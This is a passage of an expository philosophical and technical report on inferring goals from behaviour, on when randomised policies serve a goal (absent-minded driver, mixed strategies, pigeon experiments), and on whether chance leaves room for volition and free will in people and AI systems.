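Here v(s) is the total reward and entropy the agent can expect from state s onwards, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much the future counts. Setting v to zero everywhere gives back the log-policy utility. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknown rewards, but the policy has only 30 independent probabilities, which leaves one free number for each state. For example, a mouse that keeps going to the left end of the corridor may enjoy the walk or what it can do when it gets there.

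### Wanting and planning

All of this assumes that the system does the best it can. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer if we don't know how rational it is. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. (Their policies are deterministic, but we can include our mouse by counting the random draw as part of its state.)

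Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward. At least five accounts fit our mouse:

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To get the cheese | Heads for what it wants, with mistakes |
| To avoid the cheese | Heads for what it doesn't want, with mistakes |
| Nothing | Goes towards the smell 80% of the time regardless |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Always makes the move it likes best |
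| Not to make the moves it makes | Always makes the move it likes least |

The five accounts make the same predictions in every corridor we could build, so further observation can't decide between them.

The choice between accounts that fit the same behaviour matters to anyone who acts on it. Suppose a woman buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert. She may plan well throughout and want the product once she has seen the advert, or she may never have wanted it and the advert spoiled her planning. Both accounts predict the purchase, but only the second implies that the advertiser wronged her. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier theorem to show that, however someone tries to help an agent whose planner is unknown, there is a possible reward function under which the helper falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

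When rival theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no account can be much simpler than the policy. The last three accounts in the table consist of the policy and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The second account differs from the first by a couple of minus signs, so those two are almost equally simple.

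They also argue that a reasonable account of a person is much more complex than these, because it has to specify which of the person's habits are mistakes. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full description of their behaviour includes both this effect and the fact that they pay more for chocolate they like. A reasonable account must add that only the first is a bias, and how large a bias it is. People from different cultures disagree about such judgements, and individuals sometimes change their minds about them.

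This part of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann put forward as a conjecture, is weaker than the rest. An account can contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to produce it. If people's behaviour does come from wants and habits of planning, describing those may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the argument worked, a similar one would count against looking for simple laws of physics, since we could always say that the universe began empty and obeys a single law that lists everything that happens. But even if the reasonable account were the simplest, it would be shorter by only a few lines of code, and a different programming language could reverse the result, so simplicity would still barely help us distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that plans backwards.

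### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the observer's choices affect whether a system counts as an agent at all, as well as which goal it has. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can't check for any of these until we decide what will count, and they call the set of decisions a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless. We also have to decide whether responding differently to different inputs counts as adapting, since our mouse does different things after different smells but keeps the same policy throughout.

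How the theorem about deterministic policies applies to a machine depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues discuss the example of a learning program with a random-number generator, which we can place on either side. If we count the generator as part of the agent, the agent's policy is random and no teleo-environment singles it out. If we count it as part of the surroundings, its numbers are just another input, so the policy may be deterministic, in which case some teleo-environment singles it out. Since the machine is the same either way, we can't learn much about which machines have goals from the theorem's division between random and deterministic systems.

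Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish that. In physics, an object's velocity depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have rules for converting measurements from one frame to another and agree about what stays the same. There are no such rules yet for frames of agency. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest we might choose the one that predicts or explains best. In that case the choice would depend on facts about the system, much as Dennett thinks.

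### Ways of narrowing the choice

Most of the goals constructed to fit the behaviour are about the system's own actions. We could require that a goal be about an outcome, such as who ends up with the cheese, and that the system's actions make some difference to that outcome. This would rule out the doom environment, the log-policy utility, and the desire to do exactly what one does. Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which we can recover a reward function that depends only on the state. But these requirements would also exclude some real goals, since a dancer, for example, may simply want to perform certain steps.

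Restricting goals also doesn't help with the mouse that plans backwards. For that we have to restrict planners, for example by assuming that agents tend to get what they want more often than they would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they are partly about what counts as rational and can't come from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Most of us would readily accept that agents tend to do better than chance, but we couldn't have learned it from the behaviour alone.

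Penalising complexity works best when we have seen only part of what a system does. Suppose we have watched a mouse for 100 trials in one corridor. "It wants cheese" is short and lets us predict what the mouse will do if we put a wall in its way, whereas "it wants to make the moves it makes" predicts nothing until we specify the moves. This advantage disappears once we know the whole policy. Adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't restore it, because a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only the goal's complexity or only the planner's doesn't help either. The explanation that the system wants nothing scores best if we penalise complicated goals. If we penalise complicated planners instead, the explanation that it wants to do whatever it does scores near the top.

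Seeing how a system behaves in new circumstances can do a great deal to determine its goal, if we know how the system plans. Suppose we see the policies of two agents that have the same reward function and maximise reward plus entropy, but are in sufficiently different environments or discount the future differently. Cao and colleagues prove that either no reward function fits both policies or exactly one does, apart from an added constant. For example, we could put our mouse on a moving floor that always carries it to the end opposite the one it heads for. Once it has learned about the floor, a mouse that wants to end up with the cheese should head towards the smell only 20% of the time, while one that just likes walking towards the smell should still do so 80% of the time.

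*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of result to agents that value some other smooth measure of randomness instead of entropy. The result doesn't extend to deterministic or epsilon-greedy agents, whose choices reveal which action they think best but not by how much. The right kind of randomness therefore helps the observer, because the worse a softmax mouse considers a mistake, the less often it makes it. But the theorem assumes that we know the agent's choice rule, how much weight it gives to entropy, and how its world works, and that its goal stays the same. Without the assumption about the choice rule, all five accounts in the table are possible again.

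If behaviour isn't enough to determine a system's goal, we can look at how the system makes its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, from his confidence, that he will. If she were a computer program, we could check which explanation was right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half.

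We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but we would again need assumptions about how she plans to interpret what we see. Reading the code also requires assuming that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents it. A brain has no labels, so we would have to work out what its states represent before we could use them to identify its goals. Using internal states in this way also means giving up the idea that goals are patterns in behaviour alone.

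McGregor and colleagues prefer to accept that several attributions can be correct. In their view, we choose both whether to take the intentional stance and how to take it. Accepting several attributions causes very little difficulty if we only want to predict the mouse, because they all give the same predictions. It causes more difficulty if we want to help the mouse, because we have to decide whether to bring it the cheese or take the cheese away.

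## Whether randomness counts against having a goal

Suppose the mouse in the corridor wants the cheese but goes the wrong way in one trial in five. MEG scores a goal by how much better than chance it predicts behaviour, so these trials lower the mouse's score. No prediction can beat the policy's own probabilities, so the score for a choice among n actions is at most ln n minus the policy's entropy, whatever goal we propose. For the mouse, this maximum is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats, which is also its actual score. For a policy that picks evenly among its actions, the maximum is zero.

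Counting randomness against having a goal seems reasonable for the mouse, which would get more cheese if it always followed its nose. But a partly random policy is sometimes the best way to pursue a goal, and the agent would then do worse by becoming more predictable.

### Why a definite choice usually does as well

Icard's *Why Be Random?* begins with the case against randomising. According to Bayesian decision theory, an agent should assign probabilities to the ways the world might be and then maximise expected utility. Suppose the driver at the empty crossing thinks there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching. A fine would be a loss of 20 and stopping is a loss of 1.1, so driving on has an expected loss of 2. If she tosses a fair coin to decide, her expected loss is 1.55, halfway between the two. A biased coin would bring it closer to 1.1 or to 2, but never below 1.1.

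In general, an agent who takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise gets

EU(p) = p × EU(a) + (1 − p) × EU(b)

As p varies, this traces a straight line, which is highest at one of its ends unless it is level, in which case choosing at random does no harm. So some definite action is always at least as good as any mixture.

Bayesians have used this argument against several popular reasons for randomising. Medical researchers, for example, assign patients to treatments at random so that unknown differences between patients will tend to balance out. A Bayesian would instead assign a probability to each possible difference and choose the assignment that should teach the researchers most. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that for any randomised method, there is a non-random one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought.

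Icard's first reply is that an agent sometimes hasn't had enough time to think. If time runs out and the best option it has found involves tossing a coin, it should toss the coin. With more thinking, the agent would no longer need randomness. His second reply is more interesting because it applies even if a designer with unlimited time has worked out in advance what the agent should do, as long as the agent's memory is limited.

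### Agents that cannot remember

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver in 1997. In the usual version, she has to pass two identical exits on a motorway. Leaving at the first is worth 0 to her, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each exit she can't remember whether she has already passed one, so she has to follow the same policy at both. If she always leaves she gets 0, and if she always continues she gets 1. If she continues with probability p, she gets on average

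4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

Her expected payoff is a curve that peaks between its ends. At p = 2/3 she averages 4/3, which is better than either fixed rule. She gets 4 only if she continues once and then leaves, which no fixed rule lets her do but the random policy does two times in nine.

The Bayesian argument still holds at each individual exit. A driver who follows this policy always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so on arriving at an exit she should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first. Leaving is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues, she will get 2 on average from her policy at the next exit if this is the first, and 1 if it is the second, so continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Neither choice is better, so choosing randomly between them gains her nothing on this occasion, even though she gains from having a random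 policy.

McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver problem with endless identical exits, in which the driver succeeds only by leaving at the second. Without memory, she is certain to fail if she follows a fixed rule. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) would still give this policy a score of zero, because it makes her equally likely to leave or continue at each exit.

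Memory also limits what a system can learn. Icard takes an example from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover in the early 1970s. Someone picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. A machine observes the tosses and guesses which coin it is, but it has only two internal states, one for each guess, so it cannot keep a count.

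One deterministic machine starts by guessing the 99% coin and switches to the other guess for good when it first sees tails. But even the 99% coin lands tails eventually, and from then on the machine's guess stays wrong. Hellman and Cover's machine also switches at tails, but each time it sees heads after that, it has about a 3% chance of switching back.

| Tosses so far | Correct if it never switches back | Correct if it sometimes switches back |
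|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85% | 80% |
| 100 | 68% | 77% |
| 200 | 57% | 77% |
| 500 | 50% | 77% |

The 77% comes from the rates at which the machine abandons the right guess and returns to it. With the 99% coin, it abandons the right guess on one toss in 100 and returns on about 3.3 in 100, so it is right 3.3/4.3 of the time. With the 90% coin, it abandons the right guess on about 3 tosses in 100 and returns on 10, which gives the same figure. Over a very long run, a deterministic machine that guesses from the latest toss would do better than the one in the table, but would still be right only 54.5% of the time.

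A machine with more states could count heads and switch back after a long run of them. This machine has too few states to count that far. Switching back with a 3% chance on each head takes about 30 heads on average, so the randomness roughly substitutes for a counter. It doesn't help when the machine runs only briefly, as the first row of the table shows, so whether the randomness is useful depends on the machine's running time as well as its goal.

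Another of Icard's examples returns to the stop sign. This time the driver will meet 35 of them, each with a 10% chance of an officer and a fine of 20. Wear on the car gets worse with every stop, so that stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total. A driver who can count should stop at 32 signs and skip three, at an expected cost of 27.1. One who can't remember what she did at earlier signs has these options:

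| Policy | Wear | Fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 28.1 | 0 | 28.1 |
| Never stop | 1 | 70 | 71 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 20.4 | 7 | 27.4 |

The random policy recovers about 70% of what she loses by being unable to count, but only if she randomises afresh at each sign. If she instead tossed a weighted coin once at the start, with a 90% chance of always stopping and a 10% chance of never stopping, her expected cost would be 32.4. That single toss only averages the two fixed rules, so the Bayesian argument applies to it in full.

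These choices don't require chance in any deep sense. Icard notes that for some tasks a crude method is enough, such as checking whether a clock's second hand is on an odd or even number. The absent-minded driver could glance at her watch and leave if the second hand is in the last third of the dial. She needs only something that varies from one exit to the next and is unrelated to which exit she has reached.

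All of this is also consistent with Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian choosing a policy for the forgetful driver would choose a random one, because it has the highest expected utility of any policy the driver can carry out.

### Opponents who predict

An agent with a perfect memory may still need to randomise if somebody is trying to guess what it will do. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability will average zero whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call a random policy like this a mixed strategy. When both players use this one, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

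A Bayesian who expects the opponent to play rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each would always play paper, because that wins 0.1 per round on average and mixing evenly wins nothing. That is right as long as the opponent doesn't notice. But suppose the opponent can work out your probabilities and choose the best reply to them. If you always play paper, you lose every round. If you play paper half the time and the others a quarter each, the opponent plays scissors and you lose 0.25 per round on average. Only the even mixture reduces the loss to zero. The straight-line argument fails here because it holds the opponent's behaviour fixed while your probabilities change.

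A player who mixes evenly for this reason may be trying as hard as possible not to lose. MEG gives such a player zero, the same score as a machine that picks moves at random and has no goal.

To detect the player's goal, a measure would first have to include the opponent's response. The even mixture would then be the best policy available, and always playing rock would be among the worst. The measure would also need a baseline other than chance. Everitt and colleagues' ratio, which divides a system's improvement over chance by the largest improvement within its abilities, works well for the first absent-minded driver. She gets 4/3, the most she can get without a memory, whereas tossing a fair coin at each exit would get her 1.25, so her ratio is 1. But in rock-paper-scissors against a predictor, chance is already the best policy, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. A better baseline would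 be the average result of all the policies the player could have followed.

Even this measure would give full marks to the machine with nothing to win. To tell it from the player, we have to change the game. Suppose a win with rock now counts double, for either side. Someone might expect good players to choose rock more often, but they should choose it less. Rock has become more tempting for the opponent, so paper is more useful, and the new equilibrium is paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Someone who kept mixing evenly would lose a third of a point per round to an opponent who always played rock. Once they have had time to learn the new rules, players who care about winning should therefore shift towards paper, while the machine will carry on as before. (MEG would still miss the difference if it treated the opponent as fixed at the new equilibrium, because all three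 moves then do equally well.)

### People and pigeons

There is some evidence that real agents randomise when it would help them. In a football penalty, the kicker wants to shoot where the goalkeeper won't dive, and the goalkeeper wants to dive where the kicker will shoot. Icard cites a 2002 study by Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose as evidence that both appear to use mixed strategies.

In a 1992 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, which Icard also describes, people played for money against an opponent. Nobody asked them to be random, but their choices passed fairly strict statistical tests of randomness. A few did as well or better with simple patterns, presumably by exploiting habits in the other player. Psychologists had long believed that people are bad at choosing randomly, and people asked to write down a random sequence do produce too few long runs of the same item.

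Armando Machado (1993) let pigeons peck a left or a right key and gave them more food the more evenly they produced all the possible sequences of a certain length. For sequences of length one, a pigeon only had to peck left and right equally often, and pigeons learned to alternate. For length two, repeating left-left-right-right produces all four pairs equally often, and pigeons learned this with slightly more difficulty. For length three, the shortest pattern that produces all eight triples equally often when repeated is LLLRLRRR, which no pigeon found. Almost all of them instead ended up pecking in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from tossing a coin, which produces the eight triples close to equally often.

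Icard interprets this as the birds using randomness as a substitute for memory, since they used an orderly pattern when it was short enough. A bird that had failed to find the pattern might behave in much the same way, and a pigeon may peck at random without any sense that randomness works. But the birds' behaviour suited the task at each pattern length, which is hard to explain if their randomness was only noise they could not suppress.

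It is less clear what purpose randomness serves when people choose between lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva asked subjects the same question three times in a row and found that they often switched answers, but that the switching depended heavily on the question. One question offered 80 students a choice between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and another that paid 16 or 94 tokens with equal chances (20 tokens were worth a dollar). Neither is obviously better, and 48% of the students switched. When one lottery was clearly better, at most 6% did. Students typically took 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each repeat, which suggests that they were carrying out a plan. Of those who switched, 79% later said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge. In a separate group of 26 students, half still switched with ten times as much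 money at stake.

Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so switching did not spread the students' money over several bets. It gained them nothing if they were maximising expected utility, so they may have been doing something else. For example, a person who is unsure which of two standards to use may judge each option by its lower score. Suppose option A is worth 10 by one standard and 0 by the other, and option B is the reverse. Each option's lower score is 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip has an expected value of 5 by both standards. Randomising therefore serves this person's goal, although a follower of expected utility theory may think it is the wrong goal to have.

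Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that telling subjects a question will be repeated may suggest that they should vary their answers, and that people answer repeats faster anyway because they already know the lotteries. They also argue against deliberate randomising as the source of ordinary inconsistency, partly on the basis of an experiment in which subjects explicitly chose a mixture 945 times. The proportions in their repeated choices matched the chosen mixture in only 15% of those cases.

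Even when people randomise on purpose, it can be a mistake. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which subjects made the same choice 20 times in each of several tasks, including games and lotteries. People who mixed their answers in one kind of task tended to mix them in the others, and a substantial fraction did so even when one option was plainly better. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, at random. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses red 70% of the time will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. So we can't tell whether randomness serves a goal by asking whether the agent meant to be random.

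### Telling useful randomness from error

Limited memory can also make an agent's choices random without benefiting the agent. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2025), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, model a person who recalls a few random past experiences before each decision, treats them as everything that has happened, and maximises expected utility. The person's utility function never changes and every choice is the best one given the recalled experiences, but the choices keep varying no matter how much experience the person gains. In a broad class of two-option cases, the person chooses an option more often when it is made better, so the errors still depend on the payoffs.

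One example is going to the gym. Suppose a visit pays off 15% of the time, which is often enough to be worth the effort, but the person goes only if they remember at least one good visit. If they recall seven past days on average, then in the model they go about 9% of the time. Because they rarely go, they have few good visits to remember, which keeps their attendance low. If they also get a reminder of one past visit before half of these decisions, the figure rises to about 38%. This fits field evidence that reminders increase gym attendance most among people who seldom go.

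The gym-goer and the absent-minded driver both act randomly because of poor memory, and both would do better with a good one. But if we removed the randomness and left their memory as it is, the gym-goer would gain by always going, while the driver would do worse under any fixed rule she could follow. We can therefore test whether randomness is useful by checking whether the system does better with it than with any fixed rule it could carry out with the same memory, senses and time, allowing for how others would respond to the rule.

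The test does not show that the randomness is there because it is useful. To show that, we need to change how useful it is and see whether the system adjusts. If the absent-minded driver gets a device that counts exits, she should stop randomising and take the second exit. If Machado had gone back to rewarding plain alternation, his pigeons should have returned to it. A system whose randomness is only noise will not tend to become random when that helps and orderly when it doesn't. Errors can also respond to incentives, since people and softmax agents make fewer mistakes when mistakes have worse consequences. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a system pursuing a goal should become *more* random, or shift its choices in an unexpected direction, as with the shift to paper when rock counts double.

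In the bare corridor, the mouse's wrong turns fail the first part of the test, because always following the smell would raise its average from 0.6 to 1. But suppose an owl that knows where the cheese is hunts there, learns the mouse's habits, and waits at whichever end gives it the better chance of a catch. The cheese end has cover, so the owl catches a mouse there only one time in four, but it never misses at the bare end. The owl does better at the cheese end if the mouse goes there more than 80% of the time, and at the bare end if the mouse goes to the cheese less often. As long as getting caught is worse than −7 on the scale where missing the cheese is −1, the mouse's best policy is to go to the cheese 80% of the time. Its record would then look the same as that of the careless mouse in the bare corridor. We could tell the two apart by clearing away the cover, after which the best policy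 would be to choose each end half the time, or by removing the owl and seeing whether the wrong turns stopped.

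## Whether chance leaves room for volition

A system has volition if it selects and controls its own actions, rather than having them merely happen in it. Chance can seem to rule this out even in a system that clearly has goals. For example, the mouse wants to dodge the owl and has a good reason to vary its route. But if chance sends it to the bare end of the corridor, it may not seem to have chosen to go there.

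Suppose Anna finds a wallet with £200 in it. She is tempted to keep it but thinks she should hand it in. Given everything about her up to the moment of choice, including her character, her beliefs and how carefully she has thought about it, there is an 80% chance that she will hand it in, and she does. Now imagine a second Anna in a second world, exactly like the first up to that moment, who keeps the wallet. Anything about the first Anna that might explain her choice is also true of the second, so it can explain why handing the wallet in was likely but not why only one of them did it. The difference between them looks like luck, and it seems unfair to praise one and blame the other for that.

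The luck objection is mainly a problem for people who think that free will requires an open future. Robert Kane, who holds this view, acknowledges that if nothing determines an action, whether it happens seems to be "a matter of chance or luck".

### Trying to do both

Kane replies in *Responsibility, Luck, and Chance* (1999) with the example of a businesswoman who, on her way to an important meeting, sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to her meeting. Kane suggests that she is trying to do both at once, and that each effort interferes with the other, which leaves the outcome undetermined. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

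He supports this with simpler cases. If a man swings his arm at a glass table to break it, a chance event in his nerves might weaken the blow. But if the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by pointing out that it might not have. So an action can be ours even if chance could have prevented it.

Kane's reply distinguishes the businesswoman from someone whose foot slips. It would also cover the mouse's wrong turns if the mouse had some wish to explore the bare end, but not if it was heading for the cheese and stumbled. The reply doesn't explain why, of two businesswomen with the same reasons and the same efforts, one stops and the other walks on. Kane can say that each acted willingly and that volition requires nothing more. A critic will say that if either woman had controlled which of her efforts won, something about her would explain why that one did.

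### Control as responding to reasons

Compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism, can avoid the problem by denying that free will requires an open future. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that we control what we do if the process that produces our actions responds to reasons. On this view, Anna controls what she does with the wallet if she would act differently given a good enough reason.

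We can extend this to an agent whose reasons affect only the probabilities of her choices. Suppose Anna follows the softmax rule, and her reasons for handing in the wallet outweigh her reasons for keeping it by enough to make the probability that she hands it in 80%. If learning that the owner needs the money for rent doubles this difference, the probability rises to 94%. If learning something else reverses the difference, it falls to 20%. Another woman might have an 80% chance of handing in the wallet whatever she learned. The two are equally likely to hand it in today, but only Anna's reasons influence what she does.

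Chance still doesn't add to Anna's control, and Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that it can only reduce it. If Anna's reasons favour handing in the wallet, a 20% chance of keeping it is a 20% chance of acting against them. A one-in-a-million chance would do almost no harm, but only because it would almost never change what she does.

That seems right about Anna, but not about every choice. If her reasons were evenly balanced, she would lose nothing by letting chance decide. An agent facing a predator or a clever opponent may also have good reason to be unpredictable. The mouse with the owl controls the odds of going to each place, because those odds would change if the owl left, even though the mouse doesn't control where it goes on a particular night.

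### List's three conditions

Christian List tries to keep both the open future and the control. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, gives three conditions that are each necessary for free will and together sufficient:

- **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
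- **Causal control.** Its actions are caused by its own intentional states, such as its intentions.

List explains the third condition by considering what would have happened if things had been different. When I raise my hand to vote "yes", my intention to vote "yes" is the cause if I would not have raised my hand without that intention, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances with that intention. The exact state of my neurons is a worse candidate for the cause, because my hand would still have gone up if a few of them had fired differently.

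List thinks we should judge all three conditions at the level at which we describe agents. As in Dennett's stockbroker example, a description of particles would miss what two taxi drivers have in common when each takes a passenger where she asked to go. List argues that if our best explanations of people must refer to intentions and options, we have the same kind of reason to think these are real as we have for electrons or unemployment.

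The third condition is awkward to apply to systems whose choices are probabilistic, because the result depends on where chance enters. If chance affects which intention Anna forms, her intention may still control what she does, but nothing settles which intention she forms. If chance enters after she has formed the intention, she may intend to hand in the wallet but find herself keeping it, in which case she lacks control on that occasion. The unlikely action is clearly hers only in the first case, and there the luck objection applies to the intention.

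### An open future from fixed parts

A problem for List's second condition is that physics may be deterministic. List answers that a system can be deterministic in its smallest details and still have an open future at the level of the agent.

Suppose our mouse will make three trips along the corridor, and its brain contains three hidden digits. On each trip, the first digit sends the mouse the wrong way if it is 0 or 1, and to the cheese otherwise. That digit then disappears and the next one takes its place.

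| Hidden digits | First trip | Second trip | Third trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 738 | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
| 718 | Cheese | Wrong way | Cheese |
| 052 | Wrong way | Cheese | Cheese |
| 910 | Cheese | Wrong way | Wrong way |

Nothing in this mouse is random, since each of the 1,000 possible sets of digits fixes all three trips. But suppose the agent-level state is just that the mouse is hungry and smells the cheese. All 1,000 sets are ways of being in that state. On the first trip, 800 of them take the mouse to the cheese and 200 take it the wrong way, so its agent-level state leaves both directions open. This remains true after the first trip. Of the 800 sets that took it to the cheese, 640 take it there again on the second trip and 160 don't. If every set is equally likely, the mouse has an 80% chance of going to the cheese on each trip, though List needs only that both directions are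 possible.

List's model has six time steps and a grid. The detailed histories never branch, but up to three detailed states can share a square, and the possible histories branch if we record only which square the system is in.

Many critics reply that the mouse's future isn't really open and that we just don't know the digits. List answers that this only repeats that the mouse is deterministic at the lower level, which he has already accepted. He calls its future open at the agent level because its agent-level state doesn't fix what happens next, and that is a fact about the mouse, whatever we know. He adds that there may be no lowest level to settle whether the future is open. With Marcus Pivato, he has shown that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism without contradiction.

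List shows that one system can be deterministic under one description and open under another. But this kind of openness is very easy to get, since even a roulette wheel's future is open if we describe the wheel only as spinning. List agrees that openness isn't enough for free will, which is why he has the other two conditions. He also distinguishes having options from being random. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he still has a choice each time because he could order wine.

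The same reasoning applies to computers. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that an AI system can have alternative possibilities even if its algorithm is deterministic. Each state of its logic gates may fix the next, but if our best explanation of the system describes it as an agent choosing among options, its agent-level state may still leave several of them open. So adding or removing a source of true randomness in the hardware wouldn't change whether the system has free will.

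This doesn't make every program free. We can describe a chess computer as choosing its best move, but also as a machine that follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. List says we should attribute free will only if describing the system as a choosing agent is clearly better than the alternative, and he thinks this excludes simple chess computers and thermostats. The result depends on how good the alternative description is, as it does in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices.

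### Whether the luck comes back

If Anna's agent-level future is open, the luck objection seems to apply to List's account too. He and Wlodek Rabinowicz answer that one option can stand out because the agent endorses it. Martin Luther, asked to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List and Rabinowicz think he could have renounced it, but not without abandoning his values. He had two options and endorsed only one, so his choice was not just luck, provided his intention made the difference to what he did.

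Kokko includes the endorsement in the description of the agent and asks whether Luther, with all his values and reasons as they were, could still have done what he didn't endorse. If he could, he was lucky that he didn't, and it was also partly luck that he acted freely at all. If he couldn't, his choice was determined at the level of the agent, which List says is incompatible with free will.

Kokko divides a choice into a set of options and a function that picks one of them on the basis of the agent's reasons. When we describe only the options, several must be open, because otherwise something other than the agent's reasons has already settled the choice. But the function should be deterministic, and so should the two together. Alice, a kleptomaniac, has good reasons not to steal and a function that works well, but stealing is the only option open to her. Someone who picks at random has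 several options but a function that doesn't choose among them on the basis of reasons.

This also fits how we deliberate. When we think about which job to take, we treat several jobs as open and hope to settle on one by thinking. If all of them were still equally open when we finished, the thinking would have been useless.

The repair answers the luck objection, but it makes List's view much more like ordinary compatibilism, and Kokko accepts that it isn't quite what List has in mind. It's also unclear how the repair applies to the systems in this report. Kokko says that social scientists treat people's options as open but don't assume that people choose among them randomly, and List says that theories of human agency don't represent people as randomising devices. Textbook decision theory fits both descriptions, but softmax and random utility models treat the choice itself as partly random.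 People who use these models may only be allowing for causes they can't see, in which case Kokko's function could still be deterministic. But if some chance remained after we had included every reason and motive, Kokko's account would imply that control comes in degrees, and that Anna has a good deal of it but could have more.

### Applying the conditions to machines

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, argues that some AI systems already meet List's conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes the two cases in his 2025 paper. Voyager is an agent that uses a language model to play the building game Minecraft, and "Spitenik" is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. Martela thinks we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict what they do, and that this conclusion applies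 widely to agents built on language models.

An imagined drone can show what meeting the conditions would require, but not that anything meets them. Voyager is better evidence because we can test it. To meet List's standard, we would have to show that describing Voyager as a choosing agent is clearly better than a good description that doesn't mention choice. List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but his aim is to provide a way to decide such cases, not to claim that current AI systems have free will. He also rejects Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will because it may suggest that the functional kind is second-rate. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

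Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects claims of this sort about language models. Keshet's argument is that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does, which in turn requires two things:

- Its states must mean something to the system itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because we read it that way.
- The system must be able to take its actions as its own, so that it can stand by them or disown them. Someone who knocks over a vase during an epileptic seizure has not done anything they could stand by.

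Keshet holds that language models lack both, and that drawing outputs at random doesn't supply either, since randomness makes a system's behaviour vary without making the system the author of that behaviour.

List would agree with this last point, and so should anyone persuaded by the luck objection. Keshet's claim that these systems can't respond to reasons because they follow statistical correlations is weaker. We can also describe neurons firing without mentioning reasons, and we don't conclude that people can't respond to reasons. We can test whether a system responds to reasons by changing the reasons and seeing whether its behaviour changes in the right way. These tests won't show whether anything means something to the system, which is where Keshet and List really disagree. List thinks free will doesn't require consciousness, and would treat a successful explanation in terms of beliefs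 as evidence that the beliefs are real.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* raises a different objection, that List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue given ends without supervision. It argues that real free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values, which requires conscious feeling. It warns that if functional autonomy counted as free will, developers could blame their systems for harm that the developers caused. But a developer who cited List to escape blame would be misusing his account, because he thinks moral responsibility requires the ability to think about right and wrong as well as free will. Great apes, for example, probably have free will on his account, but we don't hold them morally responsible.

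### Whether quantum chance would help

People who want an open future sometimes look for it in quantum physics, where some events seem to happen by chance. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that a purely quantum system couldn't be an agent. They require an agent to build a model of its world, use the model to predict the results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one.

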